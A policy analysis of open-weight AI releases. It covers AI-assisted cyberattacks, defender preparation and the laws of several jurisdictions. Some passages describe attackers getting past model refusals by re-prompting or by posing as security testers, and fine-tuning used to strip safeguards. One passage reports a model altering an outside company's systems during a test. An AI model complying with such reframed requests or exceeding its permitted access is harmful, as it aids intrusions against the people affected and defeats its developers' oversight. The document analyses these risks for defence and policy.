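Greig reports that the FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, on Artex installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, their low price, and a lack of visible guardrails when attackers presented the work as a security test. Artex can also run on Claude and GPT models.

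By this account, the FBI didn't say whether the attackers had downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used them through a hosting company. If they used a host, it could have logged the activity and closed their accounts. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal login details for AI services and then using that access for further thefts. At least some of these attacks therefore ran on hosted models, and better account security and monitoring might have stopped them.

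The harm is well documented. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI's alert, describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. It also describes a compromise that affected customers of Cloud Backup, a service from the IT management software company ConnectWise, and led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

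The release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August may not explain the rise. The FBI's evidence points to DeepSeek's cheaper models, and Artex itself had appeared only in July or August. The November reports are the kind of evidence of change that Lambert found lacking in early October, but they don't show that publishing any particular model caused the change.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Johnson, also describes attackers using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. When a model refuses, they start a new session and ask again. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals in much the same way. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and told the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker send commands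 to a database.

Price probably matters a lot. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, a full attempt at one of its simulated network attacks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. A release policy that examines only the most capable models would miss the risk from weaker models that are cheap enough to run many times.

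### Preparing before the weights come out

Since nobody can recall published weights, defenders have to use the time before publication. Thinking Machines argues that a developer should ask whether the model is safe and whether "the ecosystem" is ready. It considers the ecosystem ready when organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers have had time to build better defensive tools.

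In cybersecurity, open models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with closed ones. Programmes such as Project Glasswing use that time to give vetted defenders early access. A developer of open weights can also offer its own preview, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

In the illustrative example, defences caught up forty weeks after publication. If the same work had started twenty weeks before publication, attackers would have had only twenty useful weeks, and total harm would have fallen from 40 units to 20.

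New software flaws are already being found quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. But the attacks the NCSC has described since then used old weaknesses. Most organisations could prepare for such attacks without access to an advanced model, by installing existing updates and finding the forgotten keys and exposed systems that an agent can now discover in minutes.

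Defenders can also watch for the attackers' tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends looking for rapid bursts of traffic, new account names created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the text that identifies a program to a website. These signs can be used whatever model the attacker runs. They may stop working, because attackers can change the identifying text, and Martin reports the NCSC's warning that future frameworks could prioritize stealth.

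Hurried patching is risky because an update can break the system it was supposed to protect. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found with AI appears to have partly caused a series of American outages in November, but the evidence is thin so far. A week before Johnson's account, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials hadn't linked the outages to cyberattacks or AI, and that the causes of some were still unclear. If patching did contribute, a longer preparation period would be more useful, because organisations could test updates before installing them.

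### How to tell whether preparation works

Researchers could measure defenders' progress by choosing a set of serious flaws that the best closed models can exploit, scanning the internet to see how many systems still have them, and repeating the scan when an open model reaches the same ability. If the share of vulnerable systems had fallen from 60% to 10%, defenders would have used the time well, but if it had fallen only to 50%, they would have wasted most of it. This would be a better measure than the number of patches, because a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it.

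The number of attacks can also be misleading, since agents that are cheap to run will make many more attempts. Suppose 10,000 attempts in one month lead to 100 break-ins, and 50,000 in a month later that year also lead to 100. Attacks have risen fivefold, but the success rate has dropped from 1% to 0.2% and the number of victims hasn't changed. Agencies such as the NCSC could publish both the success rate and the number of victims. They could also report how quickly victims notice an intrusion, because the FBI has seen attackers using Artex gain privileged access in under three hours.

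Early access for defenders should be tested separately. Organisations that get into a programme like Project Glasswing probably had better security to begin with, so simply comparing them with everyone else would overstate the programme's benefit. If more suitable organisations apply than the developer can take at once, it could admit them in random order and compare how many break-ins the early and late groups suffer after the open model is released.

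The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all these attacks, which is encouraging for preparation. But the victims had those defences available before the attacks and hadn't fully used them, so a few more months of warning may help less than it should.

A few months would help even less in biology, where developing vaccines or getting DNA suppliers to screen every order can take years. A developer whose model is dangerous in biology therefore has a stronger reason to keep the weights private until those defences exist.

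## What the law asks of developers who publish weights

As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules in the EU, the US or China bans developers from publishing weights. In the EU and California, most duties for advanced models apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and the same will be true in New York from January. The US federal government reportedly leaves open-weight models out of its safety review. China has proposed export controls with easier terms for open-source releases.

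| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement against new models possible since 2 August | Exempt from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Same duties as for hosted models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration already open | Same duties as for hosted models |
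| US federal review | Voluntary, with the framework still unpublished in mid-October | Reportedly exempt |
| China's export controls | Draft | Public technology exempt, simpler licensing for open-source exports |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must:

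- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who request it;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They still have the copyright and training-data duties because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on.

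To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet the licence condition. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 may not, because it requires the largest hosts to pass a security review before any commercial use.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the recital, an open licence isn't enough to excuse the developer of such a model. This seems right, because anyone can study a published model's architecture without learning whether the model could help make a weapon.

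Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and have adequate cybersecurity.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, the total was

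2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24

or about 30% of the EU's figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities are equivalent, but unless it did so, the most thoroughly tested open-weight release of 2025 probably fell outside these duties.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over new models on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers cover requests for information, access to models, and recalls. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market when the rules began. A recall could remove published weights from the developer's download page and perhaps from European hosts, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

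### How the Code of Practice treats downloadable models

Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed.

The Code's rules on testing and release transfer well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must define measurable risk tiers in advance and should release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. They decide what counts as acceptable, but can't easily change it just before a release. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes.

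The Code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. This standard is hard to meet for open weights, because no published defence has reliably met it without badly damaging the model. A developer whose model is dangerous without its safeguards would therefore struggle to justify publishing the weights.

The security rules cover only unreleased parameters, so they sensibly stop applying to a model once the developer publishes it.

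Monitoring is harder to apply to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that misuse is difficult to track after an open release, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Incident reporting requires information that open-weight developers often lack. The Code's deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms, and they start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If an attacker uses a downloaded copy in March and investigators identify the model in June, a developer that reports promptly in June has complied. If nobody identifies the model, the developer has nothing to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Code also leaves open which criteria make an incident reportable.

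An open-weight developer could partly make up for the records it can't have by giving hosts, businesses and researchers an easy way to report problems. Requiring this would be more useful than requiring those records.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Publishing weights clearly meets this definition. The law excludes access given to outsiders mainly for evaluation, so a developer can arrange independent tests before the release duties apply.

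The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When developers deploy such a model, they must publish a short report describing its intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. In its deployment report, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

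Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

SB 53 doesn't require a worst-case evaluation or set a level of risk above which a developer can't release a model. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented high refusal rates as proof that its weights were safe to publish might violate that rule.

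The definition also limits one use of marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's open model, to excuse its own model's dangerous answers. This gives some protection against risk building up over many releases because each one looks harmless compared with the last.

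The incident rules fit open weights less well. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If a thief modified a closed model's weights and used the model to kill ten people, its developer would have to report the incident. The developer probably wouldn't have to if it had published the weights under the MIT licence, because that licence authorises everyone to modify them. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, but this can't happen with a copy they don't monitor.

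Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Public reporting may be especially useful for open models, since a business running its own copy will often know about a problem before the developer does.

The legal duties stay with whoever did the expensive training. Someone who removes a published model's refusals with a little fine-tuning probably isn't a frontier developer under the law, even if thousands of people download the modified model.

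New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

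Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration in November and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. Large developers that fail to register face a further penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register.

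The RAISE Act applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. A company outside the state that hosts its model could try to avoid the law by blocking customers there, but an open-weight developer does not have that option, because anyone in New York might run a copy.

*New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the law by the law firm BurgherGray, argues that the attorney general has no practical way to make a Chinese developer with no American presence comply. The final law still relies on registration and civil penalties, which work best against companies with offices or assets in the US.

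### The federal review

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict their release for now. The current administration has gone further in reviewing advanced models, but apparently not open ones.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

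The order doesn't mention open weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies, which leaves some doubt about Chinese ones, though a Chinese developer seems unlikely to submit a model to the NSA voluntarily.

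The point is hard for outsiders to settle. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government hadn't published the framework it finalised in August. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its AI review framework. If the government later extended the review to them, they would have had less time to prepare than OpenAI or Anthropic.

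The federal review excludes open-weight models, where its timing would matter most. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later. A 30-day window before publication might have been long enough for similar tests, and Z.ai could still have decided not to release the weights. But the review covers only cyber ability, so extending it to open-weight models wouldn't address biological weapons.

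Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions on Chinese developers after an official accused one of them, Moonshot, of copying abilities from American models through deceptive queries. Those measures are meant to protect intellectual property. They might slow a developer down, but they wouldn't make its weights safer.

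### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and give other open-source exports simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

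Models such as GLM-5.3 should therefore fall outside the controls, because their weights are already public. But posting a new model's weights on a site that foreigners can use could count as an export, and the developer might then need a licence first if the model involved a listed technology. That could give China a government check before publication that neither the EU nor the US has. Its usefulness for safety would depend on whether officials looked at dangerous abilities or mainly at commercial and strategic value.

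The draft isn't final. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China has also had rules for generative AI services since 2023. Özcan and colleagues say that these apply to both open and closed models but focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected behaviour. DeepSeek's internal policy, if it is still in force, requires considerably more of a model before publication than these rules do.

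### Equal, lighter or stricter duties

Supporters of equal duties argue that a model's risks don't depend on its developer's business decision to publish it. The main example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same testing. An exemption could even encourage companies to publish weights to avoid review.

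Reviewing an open model's safeguards can be useful even though users can remove them, because a review can also measure what the model does without safeguards and find faults that honest users would want fixed. MacCarthy answers the common objection that such reviews are pointless by arguing that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That argument is weaker because it understates the difference between open and closed models, since a company can police fine-tuning on its own service.

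"Equal duties" can mean that all developers must take the same measures or that they must all meet the same limit on remaining risk. A law that requires every developer to filter requests does nothing about downloaded copies, which run outside the developer's control. If the law sets an equal limit on remaining risk, open-weight developers have to meet it without filters, so they must withhold some models that a company hosting its own models could sell. The equal limit is fairer to the people a model might harm, although developers will see it as stricter treatment of open weights.

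One argument for lighter duties is that some open models come from universities and small companies, which can't afford large compliance departments. Another is that rules written for hosted services may require work that protects nobody. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that treating open and closed models the same would create paperwork without equal protection. BurgherGray worries that state rules could hold back American developers while leaving foreign competitors largely unaffected.

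These are good reasons to drop duties that don't work, but not to exempt every open model, because some developers that publish weights, such as Meta and Alibaba, are large. Size thresholds are a more direct way to limit the burden on small developers. At the same processor speed as before and a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 about $14 million. Few small developers spend that much on one model.

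Thresholds based on training compute become less reliable over time because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. A test of dangerous abilities would be a better trigger, but someone would have to run it on a model to find out whether the law applies. A cheap test of the model without safeguards could serve as a first screen.

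Supporters of stricter duties point out that a regulator can't undo a mistaken approval once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues would reserve the strictest treatment for advanced models, noting that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, citing reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

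Strict national rules would still leave foreign weights available. MacCarthy argues that a ban could extend to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model much less attractive to ordinary businesses. A ban would do less to stop determined attackers, since copies of withdrawn models have kept circulating. An American approval requirement would probably also face a court challenge from developers who consider publishing weights protected speech.

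MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for all models, open and closed, and use that as leverage in talks with China. This could influence companies such as Z.ai and Alibaba that want American customers. A developer that doesn't want those customers could ignore the condition, so an agreement between the two governments would be much more effective than a ban by either.

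Because published weights can't be recalled, the law should require a worst-case evaluation, an outside check of the results, and enough notice for defenders to prepare before a developer publishes a model that would go well beyond what people can already download. After publication, the law should require the developer to keep a reporting channel open, warn hosts and users about serious faults, and publish corrected versions. It shouldn't require the developer to monitor people it can't see.
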